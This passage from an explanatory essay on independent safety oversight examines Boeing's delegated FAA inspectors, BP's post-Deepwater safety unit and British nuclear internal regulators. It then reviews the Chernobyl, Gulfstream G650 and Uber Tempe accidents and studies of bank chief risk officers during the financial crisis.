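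That power is weaker lower in the supply chain. Only two companies build the Navy's submarines, and few foundries can cast the steel. In 2022, two years after Bradken admitted the fraud, the Department of Energy told its nuclear sites to search for the company's parts, but said they could keep buying from Bradken, one of very few American foundries making such components.

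## Safety staff on the operator's payroll: Boeing, BP and British nuclear sites

An employee exposed the fraud at Bradken after outside auditors had missed it for years. Employees see things that visiting inspectors don't, so some companies and regulators give them formal power over safety. But the employer, who may dislike their findings, also sets their pay. Boeing, BP and Britain's nuclear operators have handled this conflict in different ways.

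### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Congress first allowed federal officials to delegate aviation safety work in the 1920s, and the FAA still could not do all of it alone. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing.

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, its factory needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Boeing's engineers and mechanics assemble the evidence that a design or an aircraft meets the rules. A delegated inspector, who also works for Boeing, checks the evidence and makes a finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and can take any of them back.

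By law, the inspector must act independently of Boeing while doing this work. Boeing had more than 1,000 people in such roles in early 2024, according to FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report by an expert panel that Congress ordered. Some approved designs and witnessed tests, and others inspected aircraft in the factory.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. From 2009, a company-wide authorisation let Boeing choose and manage the engineers. In Woods's terms, they were still involved and informed but less independent.

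### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The House transportation committee investigated how the FAA and Boeing had certified the aircraft and published its findings in September 2020.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS switched on by mistake. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that delegated inspectors knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided, with a delegated inspector's agreement, to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification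 work and pilot training.

Inspectors who think like their colleagues will go along with such decisions without anyone threatening them. But many inspectors did feel pressure. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the committee obtained, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show how many approvals the pressure changed, but the fear of reporting suggests that a count of official complaints would badly understate the problem.

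Inspectors who resisted pressure could not rely on the FAA's support either. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for instance over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine breaking apart.

The pressure continued after the crashes. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine, as reported in Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). The agency alleged that Boeing managers had harassed staff to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them. One manager who had filed a report of undue pressure was well qualified for a promotion but did not get an interview. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", a finding quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces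 $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*. (ODA, for organization designation authorization, is the FAA's name for the scheme.)

### The 2020 law and what it left open

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, whose provisions are now in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new delegated inspector at companies that design aircraft or engines. It has 30 days to decide and can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason.

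Under another part of the U.S. Code, neither the company nor the FAA may forbid an inspector to talk to FAA staff. The FAA must also assign its own advisers to the inspectors at large manufacturers. Congress removed a 2018 requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual. Under that requirement, the FAA could limit the delegation only after an inspection or investigation had shown a need.

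A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with an inspector now faces a personal fine. But the legal definition of interference, which FindLaw reproduces, covers only "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, and non-inspection duties that conflict with the inspector's work. By law, inspectors must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

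The FAA filled some of these gaps through its own procedures. Its *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) defines interference to include changing an inspector's pay, duties or workplace in reprisal for reporting a concern. The company must report every allegation to the FAA within two business days and normally finish investigating within 30 days, and an FAA team reviews the outcome. Inspectors can also go straight to the agency. The FAA first issued these rules as temporary notices, then included provisions on interference and free communication in a standing order it announced in November 2025.

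The expert panel examined how well the protections worked in practice, using seven surveys and more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, and reported in February 2024. Boeing had moved the management of its inspectors away from the design engineers and business units in 2021, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which help decide who is sent home when work runs short. Some engineers still took direction from their old supervisors. The supervisor who controlled an inspector's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of the inspector's work for the FAA.

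Some inspectors told the panel that after they raised concerns, managers gave them new assignments they had not requested. Other employees did not get a pay raise they had expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

A missing raise is hard to challenge because managers give people different raises every year for ordinary reasons. The loss can also add up. An inspector earning $130,000 who misses a 3% raise and never makes it up loses $3,900 a year, or $78,000 over 20 years. Colleagues who hear about it may conclude that raising safety problems could hurt their own pay.

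The panel also heard from FAA staff that agency managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the inspectors and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either. The House committee had found the same problem. When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether its reforms were working, the company did not provide any. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

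### Who signs for new aircraft

In November 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022, after repeated production defects. Boeing's inspectors kept most of their other work.

FAA employees were therefore signing off on every new MAX when Boeing built the one that lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, over Oregon in January 2024. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The FAA's sign-off at the end of production was little help because a cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been. MPR News (2025) reported that accident investigators blamed lapses in manufacturing and safety oversight at Boeing, together with ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA.

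In August 2023 FAA officials had tried to give Boeing back the authority to issue the certificates. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. In a more careful second attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. The FAA said in a press release (2026) that after eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had renewed the company's wider authorisation for three years in May 2025.

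Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the government's was a reasonable way to test whether the two groups find about as many ordinary defects. It was a weaker test of whether Boeing's inspectors would refuse an aircraft that managers badly wanted to deliver, because everyone involved knew the FAA was comparing the results. Boeing did not regain the power to approve new versions of the MAX on its own, the task at which the delegated inspectors had failed with MCAS.

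### BP's Safety and Operational Risk function

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. In principle, anyone on the rig could stop unsafe work. But hours before the blowout, a pressure test showed that the well was not sealed, and the crew and BP's supervisors persuaded themselves that the result had a harmless explanation.

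That September, BP announced a new unit called Safety and Operational Risk, headed by Mark Bly, who had led the company's own investigation of the disaster. Bly reported directly to Bob Dudley, the incoming chief executive. According to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010), the unit would place its own experts in refineries and exploration projects, with authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities.

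BP had also appointed a safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A spokesman quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said that Bly would have more power than earlier safety chiefs, because Bly's representatives in each business unit could step in when practices fell short of BP's standards. Business managers remained "accountable for operational delivery", but the safety function had the power to intervene, according to the company's annual report, quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

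The direct line to Dudley addressed a weakness, since a safety team that managers can easily demote has little chance of stopping them. Soon after Dudley's predecessor, Tony Hayward, took over in 2007, BP's Alaska subsidiary moved a safety oversight team down a tier of management and cut its direct line to the subsidiary's president, according to questions that ProPublica sent the company in October 2010.

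Much less is known about how Bly's staff used their power. BP described what they could do, but not how often they overrode a business manager or who won when the manager objected. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, the power counts only as a claim without such evidence.

BP's safety and operational risk function had its own member of the executive team for most of the 2010s. Bernard Looney became chief executive in February 2020 and reorganised the company. His new leadership team had a head of production and operations, but no separate head of safety and operational risk. This does not show that BP became less safe, and some engineers would prefer the executive who runs the plants to be responsible for their safety. But the safety function's standing had always depended on the chief executive, and a new one could change it without asking anyone outside BP.

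### Internal regulators at British nuclear sites

A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site in Britain, and it answers to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR normally expects the company to have an internal oversight team, which some operators call an internal regulator. The company hires and pays this team. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) tells government inspectors what to look for when they assess the team.

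ONR defines "challenge" as questioning a decision that could affect nuclear safety and requiring people to explain or justify it. The challenger should have no management responsibility for the activity, no interest in its outcome and no part in developing the decision. ONR separates challenge from safety advice, which can come from people who work on the project. The internal challenge team should be free to examine any part of the company, including the boardroom. It should report to the most senior safety director and have access to the board through that director.

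The team can advise managers to halt an activity but cannot normally order them to. ONR suggests that managers should have to reply formally when the team sends a "letter of safety concern", and record their reasons if they decide not to act. The team has more power at hold points, where work pauses until the required people agree to continue. Inspectors look for rules that require the team's agreement to significant steps, such as starting up a new plant or returning one to service.

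Most of this is guidance, and operators can choose other arrangements if they can show that those arrangements work, but the conditions of the site licence are binding. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee, which cannot meet without at least one member who is independent of the company's operation. Condition 36 requires the company to have enough staff and money to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. According to ONR, this covers changes to the internal oversight team. A nuclear operator that wanted to drop its head of safety from the leadership team, as BP did, would first have to assess the effect on safety, and ONR could examine the assessment.

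The regulator also strengthens the team's position when it disagrees with a manager. Suppose the team wants two more days of checks before a reactor restarts, and the manager wants to go ahead. ONR can legally order a shutdown. If such an order would keep the reactor shut for 30 days, and every lost day costs the same, then overruling the team makes commercial sense only if the chance of an order is below 2 in 30, or about 7%. The manager's written reply makes an order more likely, because an inspector can ask to see it. The team can therefore get its two days without a veto, as long as the manager believes that ONR would act.

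The company can also gain from a credible internal team, because it may then attract less attention from the regulator. ONR says that its confidence in a site's internal team helps it decide where to direct its own inspectors. The danger is that a regulator with too few inspectors will want to believe that the internal team is good.

The FAA also oversees Boeing's inspectors, but a delegated inspector's finding replaces one that the FAA would otherwise make. The British internal team's agreement is in addition to any permission ONR requires. If the team gives in to pressure, ONR can still refuse permission, whereas a delegated inspector's weak finding may be the only one anyone makes.

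### Whether payroll always wins

| | Boeing's delegated inspectors | BP's safety function, as announced in 2010 | Internal oversight at British nuclear sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | Boeing, with FAA approval for new inspectors | BP | The site operator |
| Who pays them | Boeing | BP | The site operator |
| What protects them | A ban on interference and a direct line to the FAA | A separate chain of command up to the chief executive | Access to the board, and ONR's inspections |
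| What they can do | Refuse a finding that a design or aircraft needs | Intervene in operations | Withhold agreement at hold points, and otherwise advise |
| Who can overrule them | The FAA | The chief executive | Managers, who should record their reasons |

A sceptic would say that only the second row matters. A company can get its way without firing anyone, by giving promotions, interesting work and raises to people who cause fewer delays. After a few years, those people will be the senior inspectors. No rule against threats can prevent this, because nobody has to make a threat.

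Boeing's record supports much of this argument, but it also includes employees who refused. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a delegated inspector to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the inspector had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The manager who missed out on a promotion interview had also spoken up. Such cases are only a partial guide, since the FAA is unlikely to hear about inspectors who gave in quietly.

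The best reason for keeping safety staff on the operator's payroll is that government inspectors also miss defects. FAA employees signed off each MAX for years and did not find the missing bolts. Replacing Boeing's inspectors with government employees would require recruiting about 1,000 specialists, many of whom would have to come from Boeing. The panel found that experienced people were already leaving both organisations.

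Insiders see more than outsiders only if their colleagues keep talking to them, and some protections make that harder. Boeing engineers and inspectors told the panel that they hesitated to discuss whether a design complied with the rules, because a heated conversation might count as interference. FAA staff had also been asking inspectors about matters outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers, which could lead colleagues to see the inspectors as informants and tell them less. The panel told the agency to stop pressing inspectors for this information.

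### Protections with teeth

The most direct answer to the sceptic would be to require the regulator's consent before a company dismisses or demotes a safety officer, but none of the three arrangements includes this. The FAA can reject a new inspector or remove an existing one, but the 2020 provisions on approving inspectors do not let it make Boeing keep one. If Boeing moves a stubborn inspector to other work, the FAA can reject the replacement and investigate the move as a reprisal, but only after the inspector has left the post. British nuclear operators must control changes to the oversight team as a whole, which protects the team better than any one member. European Union banking rules go further for the head of risk, whom a bank cannot remove without the approval of the directors who supervise its management.

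A direct line to the regulator is valuable if the regulator's staff will act on what they hear. By the time the panel interviewed Boeing's inspectors, they had a legal right to call the FAA, but this did little to reassure those whose findings FAA managers had overruled. Requiring managers to answer objections in writing, as ONR recommends, helps because it leaves a record that an inspector or a court can read later. The same requirement would help at the regulator. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the team supervising Boeing before they settle a dispute, but not that they explain their decisions to the inspectors they overrule.

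Fines have been too small to matter much to Boeing. The $3.1 million in fines proposed in 2025 covered hundreds of violations and equals about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. A personal fine could worry a supervisor more, but it applies only if the FAA can prove conduct that fits the definition.

Boeing had far more to lose from the FAA's control over its production and deliveries. After the door plug accident, the agency limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month because of poor manufacturing quality, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025. Its rules also let it suspend a company's delegated authority for pressuring inspectors. In September 2025 it proposed the fine for such pressure, and later that month it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again.

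## Tests run without a separate safety authority

Boeing and British nuclear sites at least employed some people whose job was to object. In the three fatal tests described here, the people running the test also decided whether it was safe.

### Chernobyl's turbine test

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even when the power station loses its outside electricity supply. The designers of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine planned to power the cooling pumps briefly with the turbine, which keeps spinning and generating some current after its steam supply stops. The plant put reactor 4 into service in December 1983 without testing this. Staff had tried the idea at the plant several times since 1982 and planned another attempt for April 25, 1986, just before the reactor shut down for maintenance.

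The Chernobyl plant treated the test as an electrical matter. A Soviet commission rejected that view in a 1991 report, an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). Because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection, the commission thought it should have required approval from the reactor's designers and the regulator. But the rules at the time did not require the plant to seek their approval.

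The plan called for the reactor to run at 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the afternoon of April 25, staff disconnected the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's authorisation. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. At 12:28 a.m., as an engineer switched between automatic control systems, the power collapsed to about 30 megawatts. The crew could raise it only to 200 megawatts, and had to pull almost all the control rods out of the core to do so. They changed the plan on the spot and went ahead with the test.

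The test began at 1:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Control rods slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, but these rods had graphite sections below the absorbing part. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. The heat turned more of the cooling water to steam, which in this reactor sped up the reaction further. Fuel channels burst about nine seconds after the operator pressed the button. The IAEA's advisers thought this was the most likely sequence.

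The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that the explosion killed two workers that night and that 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks. It also attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal.

Soviet officials told the IAEA in August 1986 that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an improbable combination of rule violations, and the agency's first report largely accepted this. INSAG-7, a later report, withdrew much of the blame. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight cooling pumps at once. The operators did break the rule on how many control rods had to stay in the core, but nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on that number. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

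Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The chief designer told the other plants that design changes and limits on withdrawing rods would follow, but neither did.

INSAG-7 still blamed the crew because they "did not stop and think" before changing the test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who went to prison for his part in the test, disputed even the revised account. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the claim that the high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable.

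After the accident, Soviet engineers replaced the control rods, cut the time to insert them from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast-acting ones. New rules set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation, and staff now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

### Gulfstream's take-off tests

Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, had promised that its new G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway. To keep that promise, the aircraft had to be close to a target speed when it reached 35 feet with one engine out. A higher speed meant that it had used too much runway, and the G650 repeatedly exceeded the target in tests.

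The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, later found that the target was wrong. According to its report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), Gulfstream's engineers had set the target at the legal minimum and worked backwards to the other take-off speeds, a method they had taken from an earlier aircraft. When the G650 kept missing the target, the pilots tried different ways of raising the nose, but the team did not recheck the calculation.

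The aircraft rolled to the right just after leaving the ground on November 16, 2010, and again on March 14, 2011. Both times, the outer part of the right wing had stalled, meaning it met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. The team blamed the first roll on the pilot raising the nose too far, and the second mainly on a stabilising system that was switched off. After the second roll, the engineer leading the tests suspected a stall. But the wing's angle had been about 11.5 degrees, and Gulfstream had predicted it would not stall below 13, so the engineer trusted the prediction.

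On April 2, 2011, at Roswell, New Mexico, the Gulfstream team was on its twelfth take-off of the day when the wing stalled at an angle of attack of 11.2 degrees. Gulfstream had set the stall warning to go off at 12.3 degrees, so it came 1.7 seconds after the stall. The right wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned. Both pilots and both engineers on board died, including the one who led the tests.

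Gulfstream had a safety review board, which classed these tests as high risk. But the company's hazard analysis did not mention a stall near the ground, and nobody reconvened the board after either roll. The vice president who co-chaired the board learned only after the crash that engineers had changed the estimated stall angle and the warning setting. The head of the G650 programme said nobody had reported either roll to him.

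The company had no safety officer for flight tests. It had employed a chief safety officer from 2000 to 2002 but then abolished the post. A senior vice president said there was not enough work. The engineer who led the take-off tests also planned them, analysed the data and wrote the reports. On the day of the crash, a colleague on the ground twice pointed out that the nose had risen too far, but the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed the concern.

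The FAA attended the board's meetings, but Gulfstream needed the FAA's agreement only for the later certification tests, not for its own development tests. On March 31, two days before the crash, the FAA refused to let Gulfstream split one set of certification tests in two to save time, and wrote that the company's schedule "has proven to be unrealistic". Gulfstream wanted its certificate by the third quarter of 2011. One director told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then work more slowly. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed to it.

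The company then raised the target speed for the conditions of the accident flight from 135 knots to 150. It began checking take-off speeds in simulations, and it created a safety post that reports to the company's president. It also increased the engines' take-off thrust by 5% to keep to the runway length it had promised despite the higher speeds. The G650 got its certificate in September 2012, about a year late.

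### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, but never as a pedestrian. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and a car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs about two and a half seconds of hard braking to stop.

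Uber relied on a human driver to step in. In-car video showed the driver looking down towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which did not work alongside Uber's system. Streetsblog USA reported both changes, along with the NTSB's finding that the team running the Arizona tests had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff.

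The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly and supervising its drivers poorly. Managers could have seen how often drivers looked away from the road if they had regularly checked the recordings from the camera in the car. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

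No government agency had to approve Uber's safety arrangements before the tests. About a week after the crash, Arizona suspended the company's permission to test. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads (NHTSA, 2020). Uber revised its software and said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

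### How the US Air Force reviews flight tests

The US Air Force flies many of its riskiest tests from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A test team there starts with much the same paperwork as Gulfstream's did. The team lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each accident would be, and what the crew will do to prevent it.

A safety review board then goes through the plan with the team. Its members are experienced pilots, engineers and safety specialists who do not work on the project. They rate the test as low, medium or high risk, based on the danger that remains after precautions. A fairly junior commander can approve a low-risk test, but a high-risk test needs approval from a senior commander, such as the head of the test wing. If something unexpected happens that affects safety, the team is supposed to stop and get approval again before continuing.

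Like the Nevada containment panel, the board only makes recommendations. The decision belongs to a commander, who is also responsible for getting tests done. The board is separate from the project but belongs to the same organisation. This system does not prevent every accident either. In March 2009, a test pilot died when an F-22 fighter crashed during a test flight from Edwards.

Its main advantage over Gulfstream's arrangement is that unexpected results go back to people outside the team. Gulfstream's managers could also have reconvened their board, but the people who made that decision thought they already understood the rolls. Scaling approval to risk gives a team that wants a quick answer a reason to understate the danger of its test, so it matters that outsiders choose the class.

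### Would a separate authority have helped?

Three accidents cannot show that separate authorities prevent accidents. If operators judged the safety of nine out of ten hazardous tests themselves, nine out of ten accidents would happen in those tests even if a separate authority made no difference. Two of the three operators had also reviewed their own tests successfully before. The earlier turbine tests at Chernobyl ended without an accident, and when similar rolls occurred during tests of two older Gulfstream models, the company's own engineers analysed them thoroughly and dealt with the danger.

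A better test is to ask whether an outsider would have had the information and the time to act.

| | Early warning | Time from warning to accident | Time once the test was failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl | Discovery of the flaw in the rods | More than two years | About 9 seconds after the shutdown button |
| Gulfstream | Second roll | 19 days | 2 to 3 seconds after the stall |
| Uber | Removal of the second person | Five months | 5.6 seconds after first detection |

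Nobody outside the aircraft or the car could have stepped in during the last few seconds. At Chernobyl, an inspector in the control room who saw the power collapse and sensibly ordered a shutdown could have caused the explosion an hour early. The Soviet commission thought that after about 12:30 a.m., with so many rods withdrawn, any emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core.

An inspector would have had a better opportunity to intervene the previous morning, about 18 hours before the explosion, when the calculated number of rods in the core fell below 15. The rules required a shutdown below that level, but the crew kept the reactor running. Although the calculation was unreliable at the time, an inspector whose job was to enforce the rule would have had good grounds to insist on a shutdown.

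INSAG-7 overstates the case when it says that an independent review of the reactor's design would "surely" have exposed its flaws. Soviet regulators approved the plant's safety report in 1975, although it lacked a required list of the ways the design broke safety rules. In 1984 an expert council considered how to bring these reactors closer to the rules but ignored some of the characteristics that later mattered. Until that year, the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Another office of the same kind would probably have approved the turbine test too. An effective authority would have needed its own physicists, access to the Ignalina results and the freedom to embarrass a powerful ministry.

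The case for a separate authority is stronger at Gulfstream. The aircraft had recorded both rolls in detail, and a pause of a few weeks to study them would have been short compared with the delay that followed the crash. But the reviewers would have needed technical independence as well as a veto. If they had compared the wing's angle with Gulfstream's predicted stall angle, they would have reached the same reassuring answer as the lead engineer. They could have avoided this mistake by asking why the aircraft kept missing its target speed, since a fairly simple simulation would have shown that the target was unachievable. The NTSB suggested that experts elsewhere in the company could have done this check.

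Of these cases, Uber's would have required the least expertise from a safety authority. Uber gave up two safeguards when it disabled the emergency braking and removed the second person from the car, and an authority that controlled such exceptions would have had months to ask what replaced them. It might still have accepted a single driver, but any careful reviewer would first have asked how Uber knew that the driver was watching the road.

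The operators' incentives also differed. Uber fits the earlier example of an operator that bears only a small share of the expected loss, because its tests endangered people who had not agreed to take part. That explanation does not apply to Gulfstream, because the engineer who trusted the wrong stall angle was on board. A second opinion might have made that engineer more careful, but higher fines or more personal responsibility would hardly have done so.

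## What the evidence says about effectiveness

Statistics from many organisations would be better evidence than individual accidents of whether safety authorities work, but in most industries disasters are too rare to provide useful statistics. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every ten years, and a new authority cuts the rate to one every twenty. Thirty years without a disaster would be fairly convincing evidence that the authority had helped, because the chance of such a run at the old rate is only 5%. But even at the new rate the chance is only 22%, so an authority that halved the risk would probably still look unproven after thirty years.

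Researchers have got further with banks and clinical trials, where bad outcomes are common enough to count.

### Why safety improves after a disaster anyway

Organisations tend to create a safety authority just after an accident, and this timing makes the authority look more effective than it is. Accidents are partly bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat, so the next year is usually better with or without a new authority. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For example, if 100 shipyards each have a 1-in-10 chance of a serious accident every year, whatever they do, ten will have one in an average year. Suppose all ten respond by setting up a safety office. The next year, about one of them will have another accident. Together the ten yards can report a 90% fall in accidents, although their new offices did nothing.

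An accident also brings money, attention and new technology at about the same time as the new authority. Engineering improved at about the same time as the US Navy introduced submarine certification and Nevada's containment panel was reformed.

To separate an authority's effect from luck and other changes, researchers need to compare the organisation with similar ones that had a similar run of failures and received the same new resources, but no new authority. NASA had no comparable organisation. American banks come closer to allowing this comparison, because hundreds of them went through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different arrangements for controlling risk.

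### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Bank traders and the executives above them are in the test operator's position. Their bonuses depend on profits, which they can raise for a while by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Many banks have a chief risk officer to restrain them. This officer works for the bank, so the role is more like BP's safety function than that of a government range safety officer.

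Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. For each company and year, they combined six facts into an index of how strong and independent risk management was:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
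- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the whole sample, this was 4.7%.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had smaller losses, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. A bank one standard deviation above the average, which would put it in roughly the top sixth, had losses about 11% smaller on the worst days of 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with losses 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method. For example, a bank might lose 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days rather than 4.7%. Banks with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage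 securities, but this relationship became statistically insignificant once the analysis allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many.

However, cautious banks may choose both lower risks and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in banks that had suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Over the next decade, these banks had weaker risk management than other banks and did not strengthen it any faster. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to last, even after heavy losses.

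The relationship remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude to risk that stays constant. But a bank might become more cautious one year and both cut its risks and promote its risk officer, without the officer having caused the cut. So they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998, since a bank does not control what its peers do. Higher predicted scores still went with smaller losses. The method assumes that changes at the peers had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is doubtful because banks of similar size deal with the same markets and regulators. They concluded that risk officers probably do restrain banks, but that changing attitudes also matter and are very hard to separate from the officers' effect.

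The index also combines the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's with the quality of the board's oversight. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, smaller losses during the crisis were associated mainly with the board's oversight. Neither part alone was clearly related to losses when they compared each bank with itself over time. The index does not record whether a risk officer could refuse a trade, so it cannot show whether a veto works better than influence.

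### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Of 372 American banks, they could establish the reporting lines at only 85, mostly larger ones. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its stock market value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive about 28 points worse, than banks with neither reporting line.

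These differences are huge, but they come from seven banks in the first group and six in the second. If one of six banks loses everything instead of 26%, the group's average drops by 12 percentage points. The study also could not rule out that more careful banks had chosen the more independent reporting line, and the researchers acknowledged finding no valid statistical tool for the problem.

Formal structures did little by themselves. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee had returns about 31 points lower than otherwise similar banks, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a return about 5 points higher. By those figures, a bank with a committee had higher returns than a similar bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year.

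Reporting directly to the board also helps only if the board wants to hear warnings. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers toward risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board instead of the chief executive still faces pressure to accept those risks.

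### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, allowed a better test. The law and the rules under it required bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied and others had to change, so careful banks were no longer the only ones with these arrangements.

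In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared 14 banks that had to create a committee with 38 that already had one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law, and it fell further at the banks that already had committees. Anyone who had looked only at the 14 would probably have credited the new committees with the drop.

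Part of the drop came from the crisis ending. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall. A comparison of banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it that had no committee again showed no clear difference.

The study compared four banks that had to appoint a risk officer with 19 that already had one. The four ended up with more risk relative to the 19, by about 23% of a typical bank's level. The difference was no longer statistically significant without the 2008 and 2009 data, and four banks are too few for a firm conclusion. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also concludes overall that neither requirement had a demonstrable effect.

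These findings weaken the case for making companies create a safety post, but they don't directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured the officer's standing as well as the post's existence. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing an officer with no authority. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that some banks may have looked at their risks more closely and decided they could take more.

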